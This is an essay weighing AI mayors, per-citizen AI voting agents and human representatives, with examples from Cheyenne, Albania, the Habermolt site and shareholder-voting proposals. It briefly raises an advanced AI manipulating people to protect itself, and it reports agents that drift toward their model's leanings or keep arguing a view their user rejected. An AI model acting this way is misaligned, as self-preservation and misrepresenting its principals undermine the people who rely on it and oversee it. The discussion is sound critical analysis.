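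Miller's favourite argument was that VIC could read everything put before the council. In WMAR's *Wyoming man tries making AI mayor of Cheyenne*, he said that one Cheyenne council meeting came with 422 pages of supporting documents and that VIC "just eats it up". He thought human officials got the gist and then voted as the people around them wanted. The premise is that a vote informed by the whole record is better than one informed by a summary and some lobbying.

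This requires the model to read accurately and the record to contain what matters. Cheyenne's mayor, Patrick Collins, told Cowboy State Daily that people thought the downtown parking garage was unsafe at night. The data didn't support them, he said, but the city was installing emergency call boxes so that people would feel safe using it. A model with only the crime figures would probably have rejected the boxes. A model that was also given the residents' fears might not have, so the reading claim partly depends on the hearing claim. Relying on the record also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the 422 pages, particularly as Miller promised that he would "never second-guess" VIC. He explained that to disagree with it, he would have to read "those horrible documents" himself.

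Politicians also do more than vote. In *The Perfect Politician* (2024), the philosopher Ted Lechterman notes that they strike compromises with other officials, manage staff, sit on committees and meet people with a stake in a decision. He found it inconceivable that a chatbot could do all this unsupervised, but he allowed that an advanced AI agent might do it better than most humans. Models increasingly work as agents, so this objection is getting weaker. In Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), he lists several expectations of politicians, including that they show genuine concern for their constituents and take responsibility for what they do. Those two are harder to meet by improving the software.

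The claim that a language model can't be bribed has the most popular appeal. Miller told Thier that trusting human politicians to value openness was like "believing in the tooth fairy or Santa Claus". A chatbot gains nothing from money or a second term, and it has no relatives to favor with contracts. But the claim holds only if nobody can bribe the people who build the model, run it and supply its information.

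Albania offers a partial test, though its AI minister was appointed, not elected. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to Diella, an AI avatar, and promised public tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). His reasoning was good. Albania is "a country of cousins", he said in remarks that appear in Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, and that makes it hard to be fair. Prosecutors then accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, nobody had been indicted and Diella's own development was not among the suspect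 tenders.

Nobody has shown that anyone corrupted Diella, but the affair suggests that a briber would target the people around the machine. Whether Diella made tenders cleaner is unclear. Koha cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited the AI ministry with more impartial tender decisions, but a later IntelliNews report still described its work on evaluating tenders as a plan. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an Albanian government announcement, gives AI a supporting role at every step of procurement and leaves the decisions to humans.

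The remaining argument is equal treatment. In a concession letter quoted in StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor*, Miller looked forward to government "where the interests of all citizens are equally considered". *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) makes a more careful argument for automating decisions that now depend on an official's discretion. An official who can say yes or no as they please has power over the person asking. Automation removes both the discretion and that power, which makes it a fuller version of the rule of law.

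A model would have to treat like cases alike however people worded them, and apply a standard that the town could accept. The second condition is harder to meet. Harvard University's *A More Equal Future?* points out that building such a system involves choosing which groups' interests come first. Miller made some such choices himself when he instructed VIC to be sceptical of lofty proposals and never to change its votes, though he maintained that he would have no more influence over it than any other resident. Even if VIC applied that scepticism consistently to everyone, it would still be a policy, and it would disadvantage residents who want ambitious projects such as a tram.

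The claims also conflict. The hearing claim describes a delegate and the reading claim a trustee. Suppose most residents write in against a tax rise and the 422 pages make a good case for it. SAM's introduction promised decisions "based on both facts and opinions", which doesn't settle whether to support the rise. Miller called himself a "rationally bound delegate", but he had bound himself to VIC, which the residents could not instruct.

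### If only results count

Now suppose that engineers fix all of this. Lechterman imagines a machine he calls the algocrat, which has read everything anyone has ever digitised, from Confucius to restaurant menus, and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It knows what citizens want, but it decides for itself which of their preferences deserve weight. He uses it to put pressure on a common defence of democracy:

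1. Only its results justify democracy: compared with other systems, it tends to protect rights, keep the peace, spread prosperity and give people more of what they want.
2. A machine could reliably produce better results than any democracy.
3. So once such a machine exists, people should let it govern.

Philosophers call someone who judges a government only by its results an instrumentalist. Lechterman thinks a consistent instrumentalist must accept handing power to the algocrat as "a moral obligation", rather than merely tolerate it. For an instrumentalist, keeping the elected government would mean knowingly choosing worse lives for people.

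An instrumentalist can object that real models have biases and can be hacked, and that an advanced one might manipulate people to protect itself. Lechterman accepts that these problems are serious, but they only postpone the conclusion until somebody solves them. A better reply is to ask how anyone would know that the second step was true. "Better results" includes, for instance, a balance between prosperity and equality, and people disagree about that balance. Elections also let voters find out that a government has gone wrong and remove it, so an instrumentalist could want to keep them as insurance even with a very good machine in charge. But this is an argument for being able to remove the machine, and a town could do that by holding an election for its AI mayor every four years.

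Sætra reached a similar position in 2020 in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*. He concluded that if models become good enough at forming policy, using them in government might in theory improve participation and legitimacy as well as efficiency, provided that humans keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals. According to the University of Oslo, he also argues that people who think human involvement in politics matters may need new and stronger defences of it.

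### Equality and its price

The best-known defence of democracy that doesn't depend on its results appeals to equality. Giving some people more political power than others implies that they are wiser or matter more, and giving everyone an equal vote is a way of denying this. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) adds that democratic institutions are part of what it is for people to live as equals, not merely a means to it. Similarly, taking turns in a conversation is a way for people to treat each other as equals, more than a cause of it, and they would not be doing this if a machine simply gave them the transcript of a perfect conversation.

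The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people must be able to recognise that they are being treated equally, a requirement that *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies to rule by machines. A vote count easily meets this requirement because everybody knows that each ballot counts once. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that no AI decision tool could make equality concrete and transparent in this way. A model might weigh 3,000 emails fairly, but the people who sent them would have to trust that it had. Bertsou and colleagues, whose work *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises, note that AI and human experts both promise efficient decisions that follow the evidence, but that AI can make those decisions harder to understand and question.

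Lechterman doubts that the appeal to equality is enough to reject rule by an AI. Dictators and aristocrats are offensive partly because they live among their subjects and enjoy privileges over them. An AI ruler doesn't live among its subjects, and if it rules everyone, no citizen ranks above any other. For similar reasons, Sparks and Jayaram think people who care about equal relations have strong grounds to welcome automation. Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* finds that the most popular objections to epistocracy, rule by whoever is most likely to decide correctly, don't apply when the ruler is an AI.

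Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. On this account, someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do. Kindness doesn't change this, because "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Power is compatible with freedom only when the people under it can contest its decisions and, ultimately, remove whoever holds it. Sparrow is writing about a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to restrain it. His argument is strong against the algocrat but much weaker against an AI mayor that voters really could remove. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, holds that authority must ultimately come from the community subject to it, and an election is at least an attempt to meet that requirement.

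Two further objections apply to the AI mayor as well. The first is that AI rule would alienate people, because they can see a society as their own work only if its laws come from their own decisions. The second, from Donahue, is that a people under AI rule would lose the chance to build a record of moral achievement together. If a machine abolished some great injustice, the country would be a better place, but its people would not have achieved this themselves.

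All of these views mean forgoing any better outcomes a machine government would bring. If it would prevent 10,000 early deaths a year that an elected government would not, refusing it means holding that equal standing, or authorship of the laws, is worth those lives. Many of the dead would presumably be poor people, whom an egalitarian least wants to fail. Refusing is easy if the gain is only slightly smoother roads. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* grants that good outcomes matter to some extent for legitimacy, which implies that a large enough difference in outcomes could outweigh the objections. Lechterman leaves open how much weight alienation should carry, and suspects that many people would accept it in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

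The egalitarian can reply that if the machine can work out how to prevent the deaths, its plan can be published and elected humans can adopt it. Democracy then leads to avoidable deaths only where voters or politicians reject good advice. They do reject it, sometimes for years, so some people would still die. But the case for putting the machine in office now depends on how often people would ignore its advice, which is a much narrower claim than that its plans are best.

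### Speaking for "the people"

Silvija Vuković, a researcher in political communication, argues in a 2024 article on chatbot politicians that the promoters' claim to offer a neutral voice of "the people" is itself populist, because it divides society into a corrupt elite and a good people and puts the machine on the people's side. Matsuda praised his AI in Tama while calling humans corrupt and "stupid". He also suggested that elections might become unnecessary, because AI would detect every person's political will in real time. The makers of these chatbots add a claim of expertise to the populist appeal by presenting them as objective specialists as well as friends of the ordinary citizen.

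Vuković argues in her later *Communication and Populist Appeal of Chatbot Politicians* that this might persuade people because the conversation itself builds trust. A voter who gets a quick, attentive reply feels heard, whatever the policy turns out to be. The first benefit the promoters claim is therefore also a very effective campaign technique, and voters may struggle to tell whether the chatbot has taken their views into account or has just been polite about them.

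The promoters can fairly reply that a populist complaint may be true. Some officials are corrupt, and Miller's quarrel with Cheyenne over public records was real. But the populist version discredits opponents, because if the model's positions are assumed to be the will of the people, anyone who votes against it must be either mistaken or part of the elite. A promoter could avoid this by dropping the claim to neutrality and giving the model a declared platform, like any other candidate. That would be more honest, particularly as Miller conceded that VIC probably leaned a little left, but the idea would lose much of its appeal.

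Neutrality would be hard to achieve even with the best intentions, because constituents disagree about goals. CNN (2017) reported that when people disagreed with SAM, its stock answer was that it would "try to learn more about your position". That answer implies that disagreement comes from a lack of information. By contrast, Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict however carefully everyone listens.

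Suppose a city can afford either a flood wall that would keep forty families from losing their homes or a bus line that would save 5,000 people ten minutes a day. A model that adds up benefits might choose the bus line, while one that puts the worst losses first would choose the wall. The models could differ this way even though each applies one standard to everyone, and even if both had processed every resident's comments and every page of the documents.

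Human mayors aren't neutral either, but they usually have to tell voters something about which goals they favour, and voters can choose between them on that basis. Sætra's condition suggests that people would set the goals and the machine would find the means. This could work for a goal like halving road deaths. It works less well for ordinary council business, which regularly involves choosing between goals, as in the choice between the wall and the bus line.

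Replacing a politician with a language model removes the politician's self-interest but leaves the interests of whoever built the model. Vuković points out that fallible people with desires and opinions create chatbots. Their interests needn't be sinister. Endacott, for example, campaigned with a product that his own company made. Walter Langelaar, SAM's lead researcher, saw the danger. He told Victoria University of Wellington that Facebook and Google were already influencing voters, so it would be better to have "a system that the people could own".

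Public ownership would change whose interests count, but individuals would still have to run the system on the public's behalf. In an interview with Denver7, VIC answered critics by proposing regular audits and a community oversight committee to review its decisions. If that committee could overrule VIC, the most important decisions would again be made by people with careers to advance and relatives to favor. If it couldn't, it could do little more than object. Even a self-interested mayor who wants a second term has a reason to fix the roads in Cheyenne, whereas a company that supplies the same model to 500 towns would lose little if one of them dropped it.

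## The case for giving each voter an AI agent

In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist then at MIT, proposed giving every citizen their own AI senator. Each senator would be software trained on one citizen's views, and it would read and vote on every bill. An AI mayor, by contrast, would have to choose between a flood wall and a bus line for the whole town. Hidalgo called his proposal augmented democracy.

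Hidalgo was trying to solve the worst practical problem with direct democracy, in which people vote on laws themselves. In the 114th US Congress (2015 to 2017), the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. Nobody with a job could study them all, and people don't keep up even with much smaller demands. His *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to questions about the talk, gives the example of Madrid, where residents could decide how to spend €30 million of public money, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes. He concluded that people are short of attention, so more ways to communicate would not help.

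### From a person's views to a vote

A person first volunteers information, which they can withdraw at any time. Some of it is active, such as answers to a questionnaire. The rest is passive data that already exists for other reasons, such as which newspapers they read or what they buy.

The person then picks an algorithm from an open marketplace to predict how they would vote on a bill, based on their data and the bill's text. This was the weak step in 2018, when Hidalgo admitted that the technology wasn't ready. Language models have since made this prediction much easier, because they can process both a bill and a person's opinions as ordinary text.

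Next, the person checks the prediction. Suppose a nurse has often complained about shop opening hours, so her twin predicts that she will support Sunday trading. She corrects it, because her sister works in a supermarket and would lose her Sundays off. The correction becomes new data, which should improve the twin's prediction on the next bill about working hours. She can let the twin act without her review, check every prediction, or choose something in between.

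Finally, the system adds up the predictions. It reports how much support the bill would have and where, along with the popularity, accuracy and bias of the algorithms in the marketplace.

Hidalgo wanted the first trials to be unofficial. In an interview for CCCB Lab's *Augmented Democracy*, he suggested that a newspaper could let readers train their own avatars, then compare the avatars' votes on each law with parliament's. He thought the idea might take 60 or 80 years to mature. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes further, proposing that each citizen's agent vote on every piece of legislation and that the citizen be able to step in at any time.

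### Voting on issues instead of parties

The main attraction is that citizens would no longer have to accept a party's whole programme to get the parts they like. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explain in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* that parties offer bundles of policies because bundles save voters effort. But these bundles can fit what voters want badly, as a small example shows. Suppose parties X and Y take opposite sides on three issues, and five voters each choose the party they agree with on more issues.

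| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | X wins 3–2 |

Party X wins the election and carries out three policies, each of which most voters oppose. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If five accurate twins voted on the issues separately, party Y's position would win on all three. Across the fifteen combinations of voter and issue, the twins' decisions would match the voter's view in nine, compared with six under party X.

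However, the twins' result would give voters 1, 2 and 3 their way on only one issue each, whereas party X would have given them two. If all five voters chose between the two complete sets of policies by the number of issues they agreed with, X's set would win again, three to two. The example shows how much an election can hide about what people want on each issue, but it doesn't prove that the election went wrong, because both outcomes have majority support.

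The example also treats every issue as equally important. Voter 1 may care a lot about issue 1 and very little about the others. She can take that into account when she chooses a party, but a twin that records only yes or no on each issue doesn't capture how much she cares.

Voting on issues separately also causes trouble when the issues depend on each other. Ana wants lower taxes and higher spending, and is happy to borrow the difference. Ben wants lower taxes and no borrowing, so he accepts spending cuts. Carla wants higher spending and no borrowing, so she accepts higher taxes. Each position is coherent, but lower taxes, higher spending and a ban on borrowing each win by two votes to one, and no government can deliver all three without a windfall.

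The twins could vote on complete budgets instead, but somebody would have to write them, each budget would again bundle many decisions together, and Ana, Ben and Carla would each prefer a different one. Hidalgo answers that people would keep rewriting a bill until it had enough support. That could work for a single bill, but it leaves open who would make sure that a popular tax cut passed this month leaves enough money for the popular hospital approved last month.

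### Habermolt

Agents might work out such compromises themselves if they discussed a question before deciding. Habermolt, a public website, tries something like this. When Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) reported on it in *HABERMOLT*, it had hosted 140 deliberations, in which 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions. Ninety-one people had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, and others had connected agents they ran themselves.

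An agent starts by interviewing its user and keeping notes on what the user cares about. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges its notes are good enough, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. It can do this without the user being present or even knowing about it. Agents can also propose a consensus statement, and each agent ranks all the proposed statements.

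The site picks the winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and selects the one that beats all the others, with a rule for settling circular results. If a statement arrives late, the site places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents revisit their rankings. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site recalculates the result.

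Low and colleagues first examined how well individual views got into the system by measuring the similarity of opinions within a deliberation. Average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from their notes alone, and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

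Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview on a subject may have more unusual views about it, so the gap is weak evidence at best. The users are a less likely explanation for the 36 identical openings. Low and colleagues suspect that the agent falls back on the model's default responses to a topic when it should be using the information it has about its user.

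They also compared ten ways of turning the opinions into one statement. The site's own method produced the statements that best matched what the agents' users believed, but they scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored above 3, but its statements were less representative. Specific proposals lose some supporters. Almost anyone can accept that AI systems should be transparent, but fewer people will accept a rule that companies must publish certain documents within 30 days of a release.

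It is unclear how many users the specific statement loses. The users weren't asked, and the two language models that did the scoring disagreed sharply. When they compared the specific statement with a plainer one, one model judged the specific statement more representative in 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other did so in 87%.

The findings on revision are the most worrying for Hidalgo's scheme, which relies on people correcting their twins. Only eight of the 91 users had ever revised an opinion, though the site emailed users something to review every week. The other 83 may have been content, or they may never have looked. Some who revised toned down claims that the agent had exaggerated, and one complained, "I don't even know what this is saying". Another user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent rewrote the opinion to acknowledge this but still argued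 for a world government, and the user gave up.

Even a successful correction only affects what the agent does next. Its earlier contributions remain unchanged unless the user finds and fixes each one, so people whose agents have done the most work have the most to correct.

### A trial with shareholders

Mistakes on Habermolt do very little harm, because nobody has to act on its statements. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes trying AI representatives in votes at company meetings, since these votes have real consequences, but smaller ones than votes on laws.

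Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers usually cast the votes that come with those shares. Some large managers now let investors pick from a menu of voting policies, such as one that favours environmental proposals. In a pilot by the fund company Vanguard, only 2% of eligible investors took up the offer. Each policy also bundles positions on many issues, so an investor who supports climate proposals except in the industry where she works won't find one that fits her.

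In the proposal, a language model learns each investor's preferences from background information, multiple-choice answers and open-ended questions. For each company proposal, it estimates the probability that the investor would approve. The fund multiplies this probability by the investor's share of the money in the fund, then adds up the results:

support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

A fund can estimate support for a proposal by multiplying each investor's share of the fund by the estimated probability that they approve, then adding the results. Suppose three investors hold 60%, 30% and 10% of a fund, and a model estimates their chances of approving at 40%, 90% and 80%. Support is 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.08, or 59%. But the fund could first round each prediction to a yes or no. The largest investor then counts as a no, support drops to 40%, and a fund that votes with the majority would vote against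 the proposal instead of for it. Fulay and colleagues allow either method. In politics, that choice could decide whether a law passes, and very few voters would know about it.

Fulay and colleagues also hope that the models could eventually vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge. A model that did this would be closer to a trustee than a delegate, and its votes would be harder to check. Researchers can ask a sample of investors how they would vote and compare the answers with the model's predictions, but they can't survey better-informed versions of those investors.

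The setting has other advantages for a trial. An investor who dislikes the result can usually move their money more easily than a citizen can move country. Most small investors don't vote, so an AI representative would rarely replace a vote they would have cast themselves. But votes in a fund depend on how much money each person has invested, so even a successful trial would show little about whether agents can treat citizens as equals. Fulay and colleagues also call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too strong. The Albanian case suggests that someone who wants to corrupt a machine can target the people around it.

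### Who controls the agents

Whoever designs the twins could gain more power than any politician, because a slight bias in the software could move millions of votes at once. Hidalgo's answer is to have providers compete. He wants augmented democracy to work like email, where many organisations run servers that follow shared rules, rather than like Facebook, where one company controls the service. People would keep their data in their own data store, anyone could offer a prediction algorithm, and users could switch whenever they stopped trusting one. Gudiño and colleagues make a similar argument about language models, pointing to the hundreds that already compete. They concede, though, that no way of funding these models is immune to capture, whether the money comes from companies, investors or a government such as Abu Dhabi's.

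The reply works fairly well against a provider that cheats openly, because people would notice and leave if their twins began to vote for things they obviously hated. But a provider that biased its twins' votes on only one bill in fifty would probably lose few customers, given how rarely Habermolt's users corrected anything. Publishing each algorithm's accuracy and bias, as Hidalgo suggests, would help, because an auditor can check thousands more predictions than a user would. The auditor would still need enough people to cast their own votes for comparison.

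Switching providers also doesn't help if they all lean the same way. On Habermolt, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions about as similar to one another as the site's own agents did (similarity of 0.747 against 0.745).

When agents deliberate, competition may reward the wrong qualities, such as verbosity and uncooperativeness. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents divided a budget among four priorities. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative pulled the result closer to what their simulated owners wanted. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. If people can choose their agents, many will choose one that wins, and those who chose a cooperative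 one will lose influence. Counting one vote per agent avoids this problem but gives up the chance of finding a compromise.

The market could also shrink to a few suppliers. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) raises this danger for liquid democracy, a system in which voters can pass their votes to someone they trust, who can then pass them on again. If voters may delegate to AI agents, one capable agent could collect the votes of a great many people. Email offers limited reassurance, because most people use one of a few large companies even though anyone can run a mail server.

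Some parts of the system can't have competitors. Somebody has to decide which proposals the twins vote on, check that each twin belongs to one real citizen, and count the votes. Lavi regards this as the most pressing worry about the idea, since the people powerful enough to build such a system would then have to step aside. Lavi's only answer is a version of Pascal's wager, in which the idea has a slight chance, but only if someone develops it.

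Competition can stop one company from openly capturing everyone's twin, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the models share, and it has no effect on whoever sets the agenda. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* recommends protecting citizens more directly by giving them control of the models, code and data behind their twins. If that proves too difficult, it suggests building twins only of elected politicians, using their public records.

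The second option would also avoid creating a detailed political file on every citizen that a future authoritarian government could use to monitor or control people. Lavi thinks political privacy matters less than it used to, because so many people share their views online. But people choose which opinions to post, and an accurate twin would also need the ones they keep to themselves.

### Opinions that nobody has formed

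*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also warns of political deskilling, in which people who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that people who take part in well-run deliberations learn facts, change their minds in response to evidence, and become more willing to accept decisions that go against them. People who send software in their place miss these benefits. Enríquez and colleagues would use AI to summarise, translate and moderate discussions among people, and leave the judgements to the participants.

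Hidalgo told CCCB Lab that a twin is like a bicycle, which gets you there faster but leaves you to decide where to go. The comparison fits a twin that asks its owner before each vote, but it fits poorly if the twin votes without asking.

After their simulations, Anthis and colleagues studied how satisfied people were with being represented this way. They had 746 Americans help set AI safety budgets by three methods. In the first, participants joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for speaking in person, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

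People preferred to speak for themselves, but they saw agents as a decent substitute and rated the two methods about equally fair. One participant, though, said, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". The comparison may favor the agents slightly, because participants who spoke for themselves had to argue with four fast-typing AIs, and some found it hard to keep up.

The participants' own preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. That small gap is evidence against the strongest version of the deskilling worry. However, the participants had just been interviewed on the subject and were rating the discussion as it went along, whereas someone who left a digital twin to act unsupervised would do neither.

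Defenders of twins can also reply that people lose no skill when software reads bills they would never have opened. This is true of most of the 9,000 bills in a session of Congress, but it raises a more basic problem. If the nurse has never thought about port regulation, she has no opinion for her twin's vote to report. Habermolt instructs its agents to declare that they have no clear position when their notes don't clearly indicate one, which seems right. But a twin that followed this rule strictly would abstain on most bills, so a citizen would take part in somewhat more decisions than before, rather than in all of them as hoped.

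### People without an agent

In his talk, Hidalgo imagined a listener asking about an 80-year-old grandmother who doesn't know how to use the internet. He called questions like this, about how the scheme might fail, "little ideas" and moved on. The problem is minor in a newspaper's experiment, but if twins make law, anyone without one loses their vote.

The 2025 paper *Agentic Inequality* warns that citizens without agents will be at a disadvantage if public services come to assume that everyone has one, and that rich organisations could use swarms of agents to overwhelm public consultations. It adds that cheap agents that can draft proposals and run campaigns would help small groups that can't afford staff. Access to a device doesn't guarantee good representation. Gudiño and colleagues note that models may poorly represent people whose communities write little online, such as remote Indigenous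 communities.

A government could build a twin for everyone who hadn't made one, using whatever records it held. Every citizen would then have a vote on every bill, but many would be represented by a twin they had never authorized and might not know about. If twins were left to volunteers instead, and sign-up were as low as in Vanguard's pilot, a "senate of citizens" would represent only one person in fifty.

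Equal access also conflicts with competition. The simplest way to make agents equal is to give everybody the same free one, but then every voter would rely on a single supplier, which Hidalgo's marketplace was supposed to prevent. A free public agent alongside private ones would be a reasonable compromise, though people with money could still buy an agent that argues better in a deliberation.

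## The case for a human in the seat

Some defenders of human representatives would keep language models out of every part of the job. Others would let a model read mail, summarise bills and draft speeches, as long as a person makes the decisions and answers for them. The first position depends on claims about what a representative is, so better software does little to weaken it. The second works only if the person really decides, which better software makes harder to ensure.

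### Why a representative might have to be human

If a council closes a care home and two residents die during the move, their families can ask the councillor who proposed the closure why she did it. She can defend the decision, admit she was wrong or resign. A model can write an apology that moves the families, but it loses nothing by apologizing. Its operator could take responsibility instead, but then the town would have a human representative whom nobody elected, and the families would need a way to vote the operator out.

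Human representatives also live under the laws they pass, which teaches them how those laws work in practice and gives them a personal stake in the results. A model may do well on the first count. One that has processed thousands of tenants' accounts of renting could give a fuller account of it than a member who owns four houses. But the model would still have no personal stake, and an election couldn't change that. Many human members also have little to lose from a cut in housing benefit, so the argument counts against them too, but voters can replace them with tenants who would be affected by the cut.

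Members also have to make deals and change their minds. Two parties that need each other's votes have a reason to seek a compromise, and sometimes one of them decides that the other was right about something. AI agents can trade concessions, and they do shift position in discussion, but it is less clear why their positions shift. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as a debate went on. Someone who saw only the final vote could mistake that drift for persuasion.

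Lazar and Manuali make the fullest case against AI representatives in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024). They reviewed projects that use language models to summarise public comments, combine opinions, represent individuals or moderate discussions, and judged each use by six values that democracy serves. They asked what would be wrong with AI representatives that worked well, setting aside whether models predict people accurately.

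| Value | What it means | Their objection to AI representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Every citizen has an equal right to contribute to decisions | None specific to representatives |
| Authorization | Citizens control those who use power on their behalf | None specific to representatives |
| Participation | Taking part in politics is part of a good life | Nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to software |
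| Conciliation | Losers have clear reasons to accept defeat, and rivals look for compromises | Losers lack a good reason to accept the result |
| Transformation | People change their views by dealing with opponents | Predictions from a survey treat views as fixed |
| Collective intelligence | Many different minds make better decisions | Agents may be less varied than the people they stand for |

People don't develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI, as the participation objection holds, but this is also true of delegating it to a human member of parliament. An AI mayor that faced election every four years would leave residents as free to campaign, argue and vote as they are now. The objection is much stronger against a digital twin that votes on laws, because the twin participates in the citizen's place.

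Even a perfect twin would leave out the act of voting, just as correctly predicting that a woman would forgive her brother doesn't amount to her forgiving him. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. Even if Multivac always named the person who would have won an election, many people would still feel that it had taken something from them, because a forecast would have replaced something citizens do together.

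Designers can partly answer the transformation objection by letting people update their views between rounds. But Lazar and Manuali also value the experience of facing an opponent, seeing the matter from their side and moving towards them, and an agent can't have that experience for its owner. Enríquez and colleagues add that this learning is part of what makes an agreement binding on people. A farmer who has heard her neighbours argue for a footpath across her field has more reason to accept losing the vote than she would if she had sent an agent to the discussion instead.

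Lazar and Manuali's conciliation objection is weaker. They developed it for models that turn many opinions into one statement, where nobody can reproduce or inspect the step from the opinions to the result. They then extended it to AI representatives. If agents simply vote and officials count the votes, the losers can check the count. It is harder to check whether each agent voted as its owner would have. If a bill passes by 5,100 votes to 4,900, correcting 101 wrong votes on the winning side would reverse the outcome, but finding them would mean asking thousands of people about a bill they had left to their agents.

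The Condorcet jury theorem gives some mathematical support to the worry about collective intelligence. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With a 55% chance each, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But if all 1,001 use agents that run on one model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 55% of the time, the same as a single agent. Real agents would fall somewhere in between because their owners' notes differ, though Habermolt's 36 identical openings suggest that the notes may not help much.

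Lazar and Manuali raise no separate objection about equality, but one can be made. An elected member is a citizen who obeys the same laws as everyone else and will one day be an ordinary voter again, while a model is not a fellow citizen. Lechterman thinks this favours equality, because a ruler outside society places no citizen above another. He may be right about the model itself, but whoever writes its instructions gains power over other citizens.

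Lazar and Manuali's verdict is milder than their objections suggest. They grant that AI agents could follow people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, with little effort from citizens, and they think the experiment is worth running. But they still conclude that "on first principles it seems a bad idea".

### What the critics would let models do

Lazar and Manuali would keep models out of formal decision-making and use them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, argue and hold leaders to account. A model could translate a planning notice for someone who struggles with the national language, explain a benefits rule in simple terms, or reorder a social media feed so that it promotes outrage less. They also accept online forums in which models help citizens find out what others think, provided nobody treats the result as a decision.

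Lazar and Manuali accept in principle that a model could summarise the responses to a public consultation, though this is a harder case. In 2024 they found that models did well on short news articles and worse on long documents, where they sometimes changed the meaning in subtle but important ways. Models have improved a great deal since then. Lazar and Manuali also worry that a model can report the common points well and miss the rare ones, which may be harder to fix. If 4,000 people welcome a new clinic and six point out that its access road floods, a good summary has to mention the flooding. They would hold a model to a higher standard than a civil servant, because the biases of many civil servants partly cancel out, while one model can repeat the same bias in every consultation.

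A consultation summary goes to the people who make the decision, so a model that writes one is already close to formal politics. Lazar and Manuali admit there is no sharp boundary. Anyone who accepts this use needs to explain what the human reading the summary has to do.

### The representative as architect

Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, a review of research on AI and representation, argues that automated decisions work best when there is a clear, stable goal and many similar cases to learn from. Choosing which streetlights to repair first meets both conditions, and deciding whether to permit abortion meets neither. Rymon therefore expects automation to be used mainly to carry out policies whose goals elected people have already set.

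Representatives would become the designers of these systems, turning disputed ideas into numbers. Councillors who want to allocate flats "fairly", for instance, would have to decide how many points a family gets for each year on the waiting list and how many for a damp bedroom. This is political work, and it may matter more than most votes because the software applies those numbers to thousands of families.

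The architect also has to answer for the results and explain them. Rymon takes these two duties, and some reasons to doubt that people will perform them well, from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. People tend to approve what a machine recommends, and eventually they lose the skill to do the task themselves. An official who doesn't understand a decision can make up a plausible reason for it afterwards, which leaves the public worse informed than no explanation would. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human and a machine together can perform worse than either would alone.

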